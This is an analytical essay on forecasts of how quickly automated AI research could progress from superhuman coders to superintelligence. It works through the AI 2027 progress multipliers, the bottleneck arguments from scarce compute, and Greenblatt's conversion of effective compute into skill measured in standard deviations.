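The formula can't represent a problem that human researchers would never solve. As long as $r$ is positive and constant, $V$ keeps rising as $E$ grows, so human researchers reach any level of AI skill if they work for long enough. The long tail of the distribution therefore represents only very slow progress.

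How serious this is depends on what people have to understand to build a superhuman system. They can build one without matching its abilities. Programmers wrote chess programs that can beat any human player, so they might also build a SIAR with ten times the research taste of the best person. But a chess program can learn from who won each game. If two AIs proposed research plans that no human could evaluate, people might have to carry out both plans to see which was better, with only a fixed supply of chips.

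The problem is therefore probably small for the gap from SC to SAR, since human researchers could still recognise work as good as their best colleagues'. It is more worrying for the two later gaps.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say they "aren't sure how to handle this conceptually". They suggest treating an enormous speedup, such as a millionfold one, as a sort of average across fields. AIs might be 1,000 times faster than humans in some fields and much faster than that in others, and in the rest humans would never succeed. This may help readers of the scenario interpret such a large number, but it can't be used to calculate one, because any ordinary average that includes an infinite value is itself infinite.

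The AIs might need only a few weeks to make a discovery that humans never could. But the forecast gets its calendar times by dividing human-only years by AI's speedup, and for such a discovery both would be infinite, so the division has no definite answer. Forecasters would have to estimate directly how long the AIs would take, with no record of human research to base the estimate on.

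## Converting research years into calendar time

For gaps that people could eventually cross, Kokotajlo and Lifland convert human-only years to calendar time with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it. They chose multipliers of 5 for the superhuman coder (SC), 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The AI Futures Project now calls this multiplier "uplift".

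### Progress with and without AI

The multiplier compares two versions of the leading AI company, one that uses its AIs to improve its software as it normally would and one that can't, apart from the static uses that human-only research also allows. Neither can expand its compute by more than about 1%. If the second needs five weeks to make the progress that the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier includes any delays from scarce compute, but not diminishing returns, which the human-only years already cover.

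Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the company without AI has the staff and compute that the leading company would have had if past trends had continued. They call this rule the "least bad solution" they found. Without this rule, a company could raise its multiplier by firing researchers it no longer needed, even if its AI didn't improve. Buying chips would also raise the multiplier, because AIs can make better use of a large supply of compute than humans can.

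### Why much faster coding gives only a fivefold speedup

To estimate how much a hundredfold speedup in coding would speed up research overall, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways a company could use cheap, fast coding to get more out of the same chips. They later made a similar list for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose gains come on top of those from the superhuman coder (SC).

| Source of the speedup | SC | SAR, on top of the SC |
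|---|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping bad experiments early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Shared blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better taste from more thinking | | 2 to 8 |
| Better taste from better researchers | | 1.5 to 5 |
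| Combined estimate | 5.8 | 417, including the SC's speedup |

The largest gain for the superhuman coder (SC) comes from concentrating compute. Companies currently split their chips among several teams, because a single team with all of them would leave many idle while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a team with a fifth of the compute would go only about 1.5 times faster if it got everything. They guess that with almost instant coding, the same increase in compute would make the team about five times faster, because it could start each experiment soon after the last one finished.

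They rounded the combined estimate down to 5. An SC would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which is a reason for a higher number, but the same method gave an implausibly high estimate for the SAR.

### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside the SAR estimate of 417 because it "feels too high". A more concrete reason to distrust it is that the gains overlap. For example, a company that already stops bad experiments early has less to gain from making them smaller, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the saved compute twice. The SC's multiplier of 5 has the same problem because it comes entirely from this method.

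Their next estimate builds up to an SAR workforce by multiplying four factors: 7 for speed, 3 for numbers, 2.5 for having only top researchers and about 0.5 for lost diversity. The result is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. Lifland would have raised the speed factor to about 10 because AIs don't sleep, which would make the result 37, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7.

The last estimate starts from a survey about a very similar situation. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies who had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. The company would have enough extra compute to run the copies, and its compute for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate.

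The answers varied widely. One researcher thought three years of ordinary progress would take two years, and another thought 60 years of progress would take three. A third expected three years of progress to take under four months, but ten years of progress to take three or four years. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the geometric average of the speedups at a factor of about 5.

They doubled this because the survey asked about overall AI progress, and about half of that comes from growth in training compute, which extra researchers wouldn't speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5 because every SAR is as good as the best researcher, while the copies in the survey are only as good as the employees they replace. The result was 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

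Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the last two estimates agreed so closely, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because both estimates use the same factor of 2.5 and the survey-based one omits the penalty for lost diversity. The survey's imaginary company has copies of all its employees, so it retains their different approaches, while an SAR workforce consists mostly of copies of one AI. With the same penalty, the survey-based estimate would be about 12.

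The interviewees also estimated the gains from particular improvements, such as having no bugs. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's estimates together and got a geometric mean of 14, compared with 5 for the direct answers. Most of the gap comes from one researcher, whose four factors multiply to between 400 and 20,000 but whose direct answer was 20, so it may not show that multiplying separate gains generally exaggerates the total. Another researcher's factors multiply to about 1.5, half the direct answer of 3. Forethought also cautions that most of these figures describe how much faster the experiments would go, not the whole project.

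Forethought describes its five interviewees as a small and biased sample, drawn from its interviewers' professional networks and most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25 is a reasonable reading of the evidence they had, but a multiplier of 10 would also be reasonable.

### The multipliers above human level

For the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25 by 10 because they estimate that an SIAR has about ten times the research taste of an SAR.

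The forecasters put ASI about 1.25 SAR-to-SIAR jumps beyond SIAR. At a factor of 10 per jump, research would go about 18 times faster than at SIAR, but they lowered this to 8 because they expected returns to fall. Multiplying SIAR's 250 by 8 gives a multiplier of 2,000 for ASI. Part of the distance from SIAR to ASI covers skills in other fields, which wouldn't necessarily help with AI research. Counting only the part for AI research, roughly 0.75 jumps, would give a multiplier of about 1,400 before any allowance for falling returns. Using this lower multiplier would add only about a week to the time from SIAR to ASI.

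### From multipliers to dates

The multiplier rises between milestones because AI keeps improving. Lifland gave AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, a simplified example in which a step would take humans three years and an SC makes them five times faster. At that speed, the step takes three-fifths of a year. If the multiplier instead climbs from 5 to 25 during the step, it takes half as long.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the multiplier rises exponentially as the research progresses. Let $H$ be the gap in human-only years, $m_0$ the multiplier at the start and $m_1$ the multiplier at the end. When AI has completed a fraction $p$ of the gap, the multiplier is

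$$m(p) = m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^p$$

Each small piece of research takes its human-only time divided by the current multiplier. Adding up the pieces gives the calendar time:

$$T = \int_0^1 \frac{H}{m(p)}\,dp = \frac{H}{m_0}\cdot\frac{1-m_0/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

From SAR to SIAR, $H$ is 19 years and the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. At a constant 25, the step would take 0.76 years. The rising multiplier cuts this to 0.30 years, or just under four months, which matches the published median of 0.3. From SIAR to ASI, $H$ is 95 years and the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000, so the step takes 0.16 years, or about two months, which also matches the published median. The 3.4-year median from SC to SAR becomes 0.34 years.

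Most of the calendar time in each gap passes early, when the multiplier is lowest. Between SAR and SIAR, the first half of the research takes about three-quarters of the time.

The table shows the resulting dates. They are from April 2025 and assume that an SC arrives in March 2027.

| Milestone | Median date (80% range) | Date in the *AI 2027* story |
|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
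| SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The median times for the three steps add up to 0.8 years, which would put ASI around the end of 2027, as in the story. The median for the whole path is a few months later because the possible delays are much larger than the possible time savings.

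The starting date now looks too early. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the story. At 75% of that pace, even the automated coder, a weaker milestone than the SC, would not arrive until mid-2027.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give 56 years as the upper end of the 80% range for the time from SAR to SIAR, but this figure is almost certainly a mistake. The upper end of their human-only range is 380 years, which the formula converts to about 6 years. Six years also fits their date range for SIAR, which ends in 2034. The 56 may be a misprint for 5.6.

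The ranges are also too narrow because the simulation treated the multipliers as exact, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the forecast's limitations. If the SAR's multiplier were 8, the bottom of the range from their step-by-step estimate, and a SIAR were still ten times faster, the median gap between the two would be 11 months. With an SAR multiplier of 139, it would be less than three weeks.

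### Steps that AI can't speed up

Some critics object that multipliers this large are impossible because of Amdahl's law, under which the steps you can't speed up, such as gathering data from people, limit the speed of the whole process. On this argument, a multiplier of 25 allows at most 4% of the work to stay at its original speed, or two weeks in a 2,000-hour working year. The limit is one day for a multiplier of 250 and one hour for 2,000.

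Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that bottlenecks matter, but reply that the speed of today's tasks doesn't limit the speed of progress, since AI could also change which tasks researchers do. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, then by Amdahl's law the AI can at most double the rate of experiments. If each experiment is also five times as informative, researchers learn up to ten times as much in the same period.

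In general, if a share $a$ of the work can't go any faster, the rest goes $s$ times faster and each experiment becomes $q$ times as valuable, then

$$M = \frac{q}{a + (1-a)/s}$$

Amdahl's law applies when $q$ is 1. If a tenth of the work remains at human speed, a multiplier of 250 requires experiments at least 25 times as valuable as today's.

This reply is logically convincing, because the time a task takes is a poor guide to its value. Researchers' descriptions in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* suggest that forming hypotheses and planning research are vital but take up relatively little of a project. An AI that did this work instantly would save little time, but it could make the project far more valuable by doing the work much better. The reply doesn't establish whether anyone can make experiments 25 times as valuable.

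Better taste also doesn't help with delays unrelated to the number of experiments. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. For example, developers of self-driving cars have to test them on real roads to discover how they fail, and people may not want to be test subjects. This is a bigger problem for ASI, which has to excel in every field, than for an SAR, which can do most of its work inside a data centre.

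Training is a delay of this kind even in AI research. The 80% range for the time from SIAR to ASI starts at 0.01 years, or less than four days. But a company can't benefit from many of an AI's ideas, however good, until it has trained a model that uses them. In the *AI 2027* story, the company avoids some of this delay by continuing to train existing models instead of starting from scratch. The AI Futures Project began simulating the leading model's training run in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. Halstead also allowed for unforeseen bottlenecks by giving a 25% chance that something would make the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI take at least six months.

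### Scarce compute for experiments

Even an AI with excellent research taste needs compute to run experiments. At a multiplier of 250, the company makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in about a day and a half, and at 2,000, in less than four and a half hours. It has only the compute available in that time to learn what it would otherwise have learned from a year of experiments.

Most of Forethought's interviewees thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit on a fully automated company. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Another doubted that small experiments could always replace large ones, because some methods work only at scale. Training on human feedback, for instance, may not improve a model as small as GPT-2, even though it works well on GPT-4.

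Choosing better experiments eases the shortage but doesn't remove it. Once the AIs choose experiments as well as anyone could, further progress depends on how many the company can run. One interviewee thought many humans were already good at choosing and that noise in the results limited how much better anyone could get. Another suspected a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an AI that could pick them out would gain a lot.

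Economists study this sort of question with a production function, an equation for how much output a given combination of inputs produces. METR (2026) uses one to ask how much more research value someone creates by writing eight times as much code. The answer depends on how important code is and on whether it can make up for a shortage of everything else. Davidson applies the same approach to thinking and compute in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

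$$Y = \left[\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is compute and $L$ is the amount of thinking that goes into research, all relative to today. The parameter $\rho$ sets how well thinking can substitute for compute. When $\rho$ is negative and compute is fixed, no amount of thinking can raise $Y$ above $2^{-1/\rho}$.

Davidson reports that estimates of $\rho$ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap software progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. The table shows how such ceilings would change Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast if their multiplier rose as they expected and then stopped at the ceiling.

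| $\rho$ | Maximum speed | Time from SC to ASI (sum of the median steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0.8 years |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 0.8 years |
| −0.15 | 102 times | 1.6 years |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 3.9 years |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 21 years |
| −1 | 2 times | 59 years |

Davidson thinks $\rho$ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The published estimates come from industries like manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe the effect of adding more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. As algorithms become more efficient, a company can run more experiments on the same chips, so the scarce input isn't really fixed.

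A sceptic could answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing as AI does. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of such experiments that supply could support has fallen sharply over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

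This is a good reply to the claim that $\rho$ is as low as −0.4, but the range Davidson considers likely is still wide. Across that range, the time from SC to ASI in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast would vary from ten months to nearly four years.

Their own sources support different parts of this range. In Davidson's equation, 900 times as much thinking makes progress 30 times faster if $\rho$ is 0 and about 10 times faster if it is −0.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 21 for speed and numbers corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.06, a very weak bottleneck. But the typical answer from the five researchers in Forethought's survey, who considered the same 900-fold increase, implies about a tenfold speedup in software. That corresponds to a $\rho$ of −0.2 and a ceiling of 32, which is only slightly above the SAR's multiplier and far below the SIAR's.

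The forecast can still exceed that ceiling if research taste works differently from other kinds of thinking. Davidson's equation treats smarter researchers as more $L$, so the ceiling applies to them too. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat better taste as a multiplier on the value of every experiment, which has the same effect as raising the ceiling. If AIs had ten times the taste, a limit of 32 would become 320, enough for a SIAR though not for ASI. Their survey of top and median researchers gives this some support within the human range, because respondents estimated how much faster a company would go with better people and the same compute, but nobody has comparable evidence for taste beyond the best humans.

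Informal polls suggest that compute isn't a severe bottleneck for most researchers today. The six AI safety researchers who estimated the effect of losing compute also estimated the effect of having ten times as much, and their median guess was that they would work only 1.18 times as fast. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, about a quarter of respondents expected a gain of less than 20%. But these people probably use less compute than researchers at leading companies, and they were describing a world where human thinking is scarce. With 900 times as much thinking and the same chips, compute would matter much more.

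Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. That growth equals 12 to 22 years of software progress at the historical pace that *GATE* cites. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median path fits almost 120 years of human-only research into about one calendar year, although a year of work by a fixed staff would achieve less than a historical year did.

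The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model explicitly includes compute for experiments and lets its supply grow during takeoff. With Lifland's estimates, the model's median takeoff is slower than the April forecast's, mainly because of a new method for estimating how quickly research taste improves. It still gives a 38% chance that AI will get from SC to ASI at least as fast as the April median.

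## Converting effective compute into ability beyond the best humans

A progress multiplier gives only the pace of software progress. To estimate how capable the resulting AIs would be, a forecaster also has to convert orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute into skill. Greenblatt tried this in the June 2025 Redwood Research post. Greenblatt calls the post more speculative and confusing than usual, but it shows enough of the working for readers to check most of the steps.

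### Six orders of magnitude from start to finish

Greenblatt's median guess is that software would improve by 6 OOMs in the year after AIs fully automate AI research, if the company goes as fast as possible. Greenblatt estimates that hardware and software together were raising effective compute about 15-fold a year in 2025, so 6 OOMs is about five years of overall AI progress at that pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives similar figures of over 10-fold a year from pretraining, the main stage of training, and over 30-fold a year judging by the capabilities of the best models.

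For each OOM, Greenblatt speculates that the company could run 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast, and improve their rank among human professionals 20-fold. These gains correspond to Bostrom's three categories of numbers, speed and quality. An AI that goes from being the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best has improved its rank 20-fold. Once it is the best, another 20-fold improvement makes it as good as the best engineer from 20 Earths.

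Greenblatt guesses that at full automation, the company could run the equivalent of 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed. That is as much labour as a million human researchers would provide, while Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 1.5 million. Faster thinking accounts for only a factor of 5 in the speed. Working around the clock adds a factor of 3, better coordination adds 2, and adjusting the compute to the task or switching to a cheaper, faster model adds another 2. The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50.

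| | At full automation | Gain from 6 OOMs | After 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 3<sup>6</sup>, or about 1,000 | 20 million |
| Speed, relative to humans | 50 times | 1.25<sup>6</sup>, or about 4 | 200 times |
| Labour (copies times speed) | 1 million workers | About 4,000 | 4 billion workers |
| Rank in AI research | 10th best | 20<sup>6</sup>, or about 100 million | Best of 10 million Earths |
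| Rank in similar professions | 100th best | 20<sup>6</sup>, or about 100 million | Best of 1 million Earths |

The rounding raises the estimate. Without it, there would be 14.6 million copies at 191 times human speed, or the labour of 2.8 billion workers. The difference hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about the inputs.

Greenblatt prefers a version that measures skill in standard deviations (SDs). It keeps the gains in copies and speed but replaces the 20-fold gain in rank with about 1.2 SDs per OOM, so 6 OOMs add 7.2 SDs. The AIs start about 0.5 SDs below the best human in AI research and 1 SD below in other research fields, so they end up 6 to 7 SDs above the best humans.

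The AIs' total labour would be of the same order of magnitude as humanity's, and each AI would be far more skilled than any person. Greenblatt estimates about a 50% chance that within a year they could make technological progress as transformative as an extreme version of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom).

### More copies or better ones

A company could put more of its progress into skill and less into copies. Greenblatt includes copies partly because some work divides well between them. The company would also have to shorten its training runs to fit several generations of AI into one year, which favours smaller and faster models. Greenblatt later guessed that concentrating on skill would raise the gain from 1.2 SDs per OOM to only 1.3 or 1.4, because some discoveries make AIs cheaper or faster without making them smarter.

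Copies alone probably wouldn't be enough either. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026).

Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone leaves the tasks that still need humans as a bottleneck, while improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires a returns parameter above 1 for both, and Tadepalli's estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, but efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

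Greenblatt's example begins when AIs have already taken over nearly all the tasks, so capability, in the sense of automating more tasks, can increase only a little further. Tadepalli treats doing an automated task better as equivalent to doing it more efficiently, so all of Greenblatt's gains would count as efficiency.

Data on efficiency allow a rough check of Greenblatt's figures. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to run an AI with a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, excluding hardware improvements. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train an AI of fixed ability falls about sixfold a year. Together, these estimates imply that an OOM of software progress cuts the compute needed to run an equally good AI about 4.5-fold.

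Greenblatt assumes a larger total gain. Three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed do 3.75 times as much thinking on the same chips, and each copy is also smarter. If the company didn't want the extra skill, it could train smaller models and cut the compute needed to run them by roughly another factor of 3, for a total gain of about 11 times. On these figures, the assumed gain looks more than twice as large as the evidence supports. But this check is weak, because each OOM would take years longer at the slower pace of software progress that *GATE* cites, and the saving would then be larger than Greenblatt's.

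### Why rank and standard deviations diverge

Rank and standard deviations give similar answers for a fairly good professional and very different ones above the best human. Let $f$ be the fraction of professionals who are better than the AI after $E$ OOMs of progress. The two versions are

$$f_{\text{rank}} = f_0 \times 20^{-E} \qquad\qquad f_{\text{SD}} = 1 - \Phi(z_0 + 1.2E)$$

where $f_0$ is the fraction at the start, $z_0$ is the AI's starting position in SDs above the median, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. In the rank version, every OOM divides the fraction by 20. In the SD version, each OOM divides it by more than the last, because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end.

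Greenblatt illustrates this with a profession of 2 million people:

| SDs above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | |
| 1 | 317,000 | 3 times |
| 2 | 45,500 | 7 times |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17 times |
| 4 | 63 | 43 times |
| 5 | Best of about 2 Earths | 110 times |
| 6 | Best of about 500 Earths | 290 times |
| 7 | Best of about 400,000 Earths | 770 times |

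A gain of 1.2 SDs improves rank 20-fold for someone at about the 93rd percentile, but about 250-fold for an AI that starts 3.8 SDs above the median.

After 6 OOMs, the rank version makes the AI as good as the best person from a million Earths in professions similar to AI research, which is about 7 SDs above the median. The SD version puts it about 11 SDs above. Finding a person that good would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> Earths, if such a person is possible. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably doesn't extend past 7 to 9 SDs above the median without aggressive genetic engineering. Beyond that, an SD figure only extrapolates whatever underlying trait makes some people better than others.

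Greenblatt's main argument for the SD version comes from the board game Go. Developers in 2025 could have used 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute to build a Go program perhaps 3 to 8 OOMs beyond the level at which AIs start beating the best human. Greenblatt believes this program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. If each OOM improves rank 20-fold, a lead of 3 OOMs makes the program only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths, and matching the best from a billion would take a lead of about 7 OOMs. If each OOM instead adds 1.2 SDs, and each Earth has a million players, a lead of 3 OOMs makes the program as good as the best player from about 30 billion Earths.

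So the evidence from Go supports the SD version unless the program's lead is near the top of Greenblatt's range. This is decent evidence that skill can far exceed what the rank version predicts, though nobody can test the claim about a billion Earths. But progress above human level may be unusually easy in Go, because the game has clear winners and a program can practise against itself without limit.

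Greenblatt expects the rank version to be more accurate near the top of the human range, because AIs have historically taken longer to pass through that range than the SD version predicts. Combining the two seems sensible, with slower progress past the last few human experts and faster progress after that. This would delay the superhuman AI researcher more than the steps beyond it.

### Where 1.2 standard deviations comes from

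Greenblatt's evidence consists of a few comparisons from before mid-2025. In one, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on AP Calculus. The average gain is 1.2 SDs, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude (OOM).

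Exams are a poor substitute for research. GPT-4 also already scored close to the maximum on the verbal GRE, which may hide some of the improvement. Greenblatt admits to using the spread of scores among the general population to estimate SDs within a profession. Professionals are a selected group and probably vary less, so one SD among exam-takers could be more than one SD among researchers, which would make the estimate too low.

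The next comparison uses OpenAI's early reasoning models, which were trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) to think at length before answering. At Codeforces programming contests and the AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used 10 times the compute of o1. Greenblatt guesses that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was about as large, which again gives 1 SD per OOM.

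However, these tenfold increases cover only reinforcement learning. Suppose o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for all its earlier training, and o1 had the same earlier training but a tenth of the reinforcement learning. Total training compute would then have less than doubled from o1 to o3, and a gain of one SD would imply about 4 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt replies that reinforcement learning drives most of the improvement on such tasks, so leaving out the rest causes only a mild underestimate.

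Epoch AI estimated that matching the benefits of reasoning on mathematics and science benchmarks would have taken about 10 times as much pretraining, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. Yet the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. The gains seem largest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in Codeforces and the AIME. The same training might improve research taste much less.

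Game-playing AI suggests a faster rate. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts this as 1.9 SDs for a little under 3 times the compute, or more than 4 SDs per OOM. But Greenblatt read the figures off a graph, and comparing moments within a single run can make progress look too fast. A run planned to end at hour 15 might use a smaller model and different settings, and so play better at that point than the longer run did. Greenblatt settles on 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, and perhaps only 1 if the program can't search through possible moves while it plays.

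The highest estimate comes from human brain size. People whose brains are one SD (about 12%) larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 successive increases of 12%. If brain size corresponds directly to training compute, that gives 6 SDs per OOM.

The estimate depends on the assumed relationship between brain size and compute. AI developers who make a model 10 times larger usually also give it about 10 times as much data, which takes 100 times the compute. Applying the same scaling to brains halves the estimate to 3 SDs per OOM. Larger brains may also have more synapses for their size. Assuming a 12% larger brain has 19% more synapses, Greenblatt gives 5 SDs per OOM, but the arithmetic gives about 4.

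The correlation may also be partly misleading, because ageing shrinks brains and lowers IQ in other ways too, and harmful mutations could do the same. A bigger problem is that the estimate extrapolates from ordinary differences between people to a brain 10 times the normal size. Greenblatt gives this estimate little weight but still raises the final figure from about 1 to 1.2 because of it. Greenblatt expects returns to move closer to those of the brain as AIs become very superhuman, which is possible but has little direct support.

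### Newer measurements

A reader of Greenblatt's post applied the exam method to a virology test with percentiles for human experts. GPT-4 Turbo scored at the 43rd percentile and o3 at the 94th, a gain of 1.7 SDs. The reader put progress at about 0.9 SDs a year, or 0.75 SDs per OOM if effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year. But the reader dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, and OpenAI announced it that November. With the later date, the rate is 1.2 SDs a year, or 1.0 per OOM. This comparison avoids one weakness of the earlier exams because it uses the spread among experts in a single field.

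Benchmark scores can also give a rough rate for converting effective compute into ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts AI models and tests on one scale of difficulty. At a fixed amount of training compute, models gained a median of about 0.4 units a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell about 10-fold a year, so one OOM of software progress corresponds to roughly 0.4 units.

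The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab then used scores on technical and scientific benchmarks to place people on the scale, with domain experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. Closing that gap would take about 5 OOMs, or about 4 if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. If top performers are 3 SDs above the typical expert, each OOM adds 0.6 to 0.8 SDs, well below Greenblatt's rate.

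These figures are very rough. Estimates of the yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and *Rosetta Stone* calls that method "quite unreliable". The Policy Lab's top-performer level comes from just two scores, one by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one by the best player of a game about identifying where photos were taken. The lab also left out 8 of 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people but hard for AI. With those included, average people ranked above experts.

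The newer evidence therefore doesn't narrow the range much. It fits a rate of about 1 SD per OOM, or a little less, at skill levels where humans can still be compared. The rates of 4 and above come from Go and brain size, the comparisons least like training a language model to do research.

### Counting gaps at the observed pace

Greenblatt also checks the result with a method that doesn't convert OOMs into SDs. Suppose AI took 2 years, at the normal pace of progress, to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. If the company then makes 5 years of progress in one year, AI should improve by a further 2.5 times that gap. In a field of 2 million people, Greenblatt guesses that the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the field's median and the best few are 4.5 above. The gap is then 3 SDs, so AI would improve by 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from the main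 method.

The agreement means little because Greenblatt chose the 2-year figure as an example. At 1.2 OOMs of progress a year, crossing 3 SDs in 2 years is the same as assuming 1.25 SDs per OOM. If crossing them took 3 years instead, the same 5 years of progress would add only 5 SDs.

This method also has to account for AI already speeding up research while AIs pass through the human range. In another of Greenblatt's examples, AIs match the median employee at the start of 2027 and fully automate research at the start of 2028, and progress in between averages 3 times the earlier pace. The gap takes one calendar year but equals 3 years of progress at the earlier pace, so 5 more years of progress at that pace equals about 1.7 gaps. Counting the gap as one year would give 5 gaps and greatly exaggerate the takeoff.

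The advantage of this check is that forecasters could eventually replace the example with observations. Suppose AI's research taste reached the median researcher's level in September 2026, as Lifland and colleagues estimate with their model. If AIs match the best researchers a year later, and progress averages twice the earlier pace until then, closing the gap will have taken 2 years of progress at the earlier pace, as Greenblatt supposed. To use the method properly, forecasters would need direct tests of research taste instead of a model's estimate.

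### How much effective compute a SIAR needs

Greenblatt's rates give a rough idea of how much software progress separates a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) from a superintelligent one (SIAR). The distance is two median-to-top gaps, so if one gap is 3 SDs, the AI has to improve by 6 SDs. Dividing 6 by the number of SDs per OOM gives the effective compute required:

| SDs per OOM | Basis | OOMs from SAR to SIAR | Years at *GATE*'s historical pace | Years at sixfold a year |
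|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Low estimate from benchmark scores | 10 | 25 to 44 | 13 |
| 1 | Exams and reasoning models | 6 | 15 to 27 | 8 |
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's estimate | 5 | 12 to 22 | 6 |
| 4 | High estimate from AlphaGo Zero | 1.5 | 4 to 7 | 2 |
| 6 | High estimate from brain size | 1 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 1.3 |

The last two columns show how long software progress would take at past rates, without the speedup from automated research. These times vary far more than the definition of SIAR does. At Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM, the company needs 5 OOMs, which means making software 100,000 times as efficient. At 4 SDs per OOM, it needs 1.5 OOMs, or software about 30 times as efficient.

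The estimate of 5 OOMs fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast fairly well. The 19 years of human-only research in their forecast would produce 4 to 8 OOMs at the pace *GATE* cites, which implies 0.8 to 1.4 SDs per OOM, though a fixed staff would probably produce fewer OOMs. At sixfold a year, 19 years would produce almost 15 OOMs, and the estimate would no longer fit their forecast.

Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM also comes with extra copies and speed, which a SIAR doesn't need. Over 5 OOMs, the company would get 243 times as many copies, each 3 times as fast. If it concentrated on skill and gained 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, it would need about 4.5 OOMs instead of 5, a small reduction for giving up so much labour.

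An AI that is 6 SDs better may not be much more useful. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, Greenblatt doesn't expect the benefits of greater research skill to stop at the level of the best human. But the benefits could start to shrink soon after that level, and 6 SDs is more than the distance from the median professional to the best of 2 million. Such an AI would still be a SIAR under the December definition, which is based on SDs, but it might not be one under the April definition, which is based on the value of its labour.

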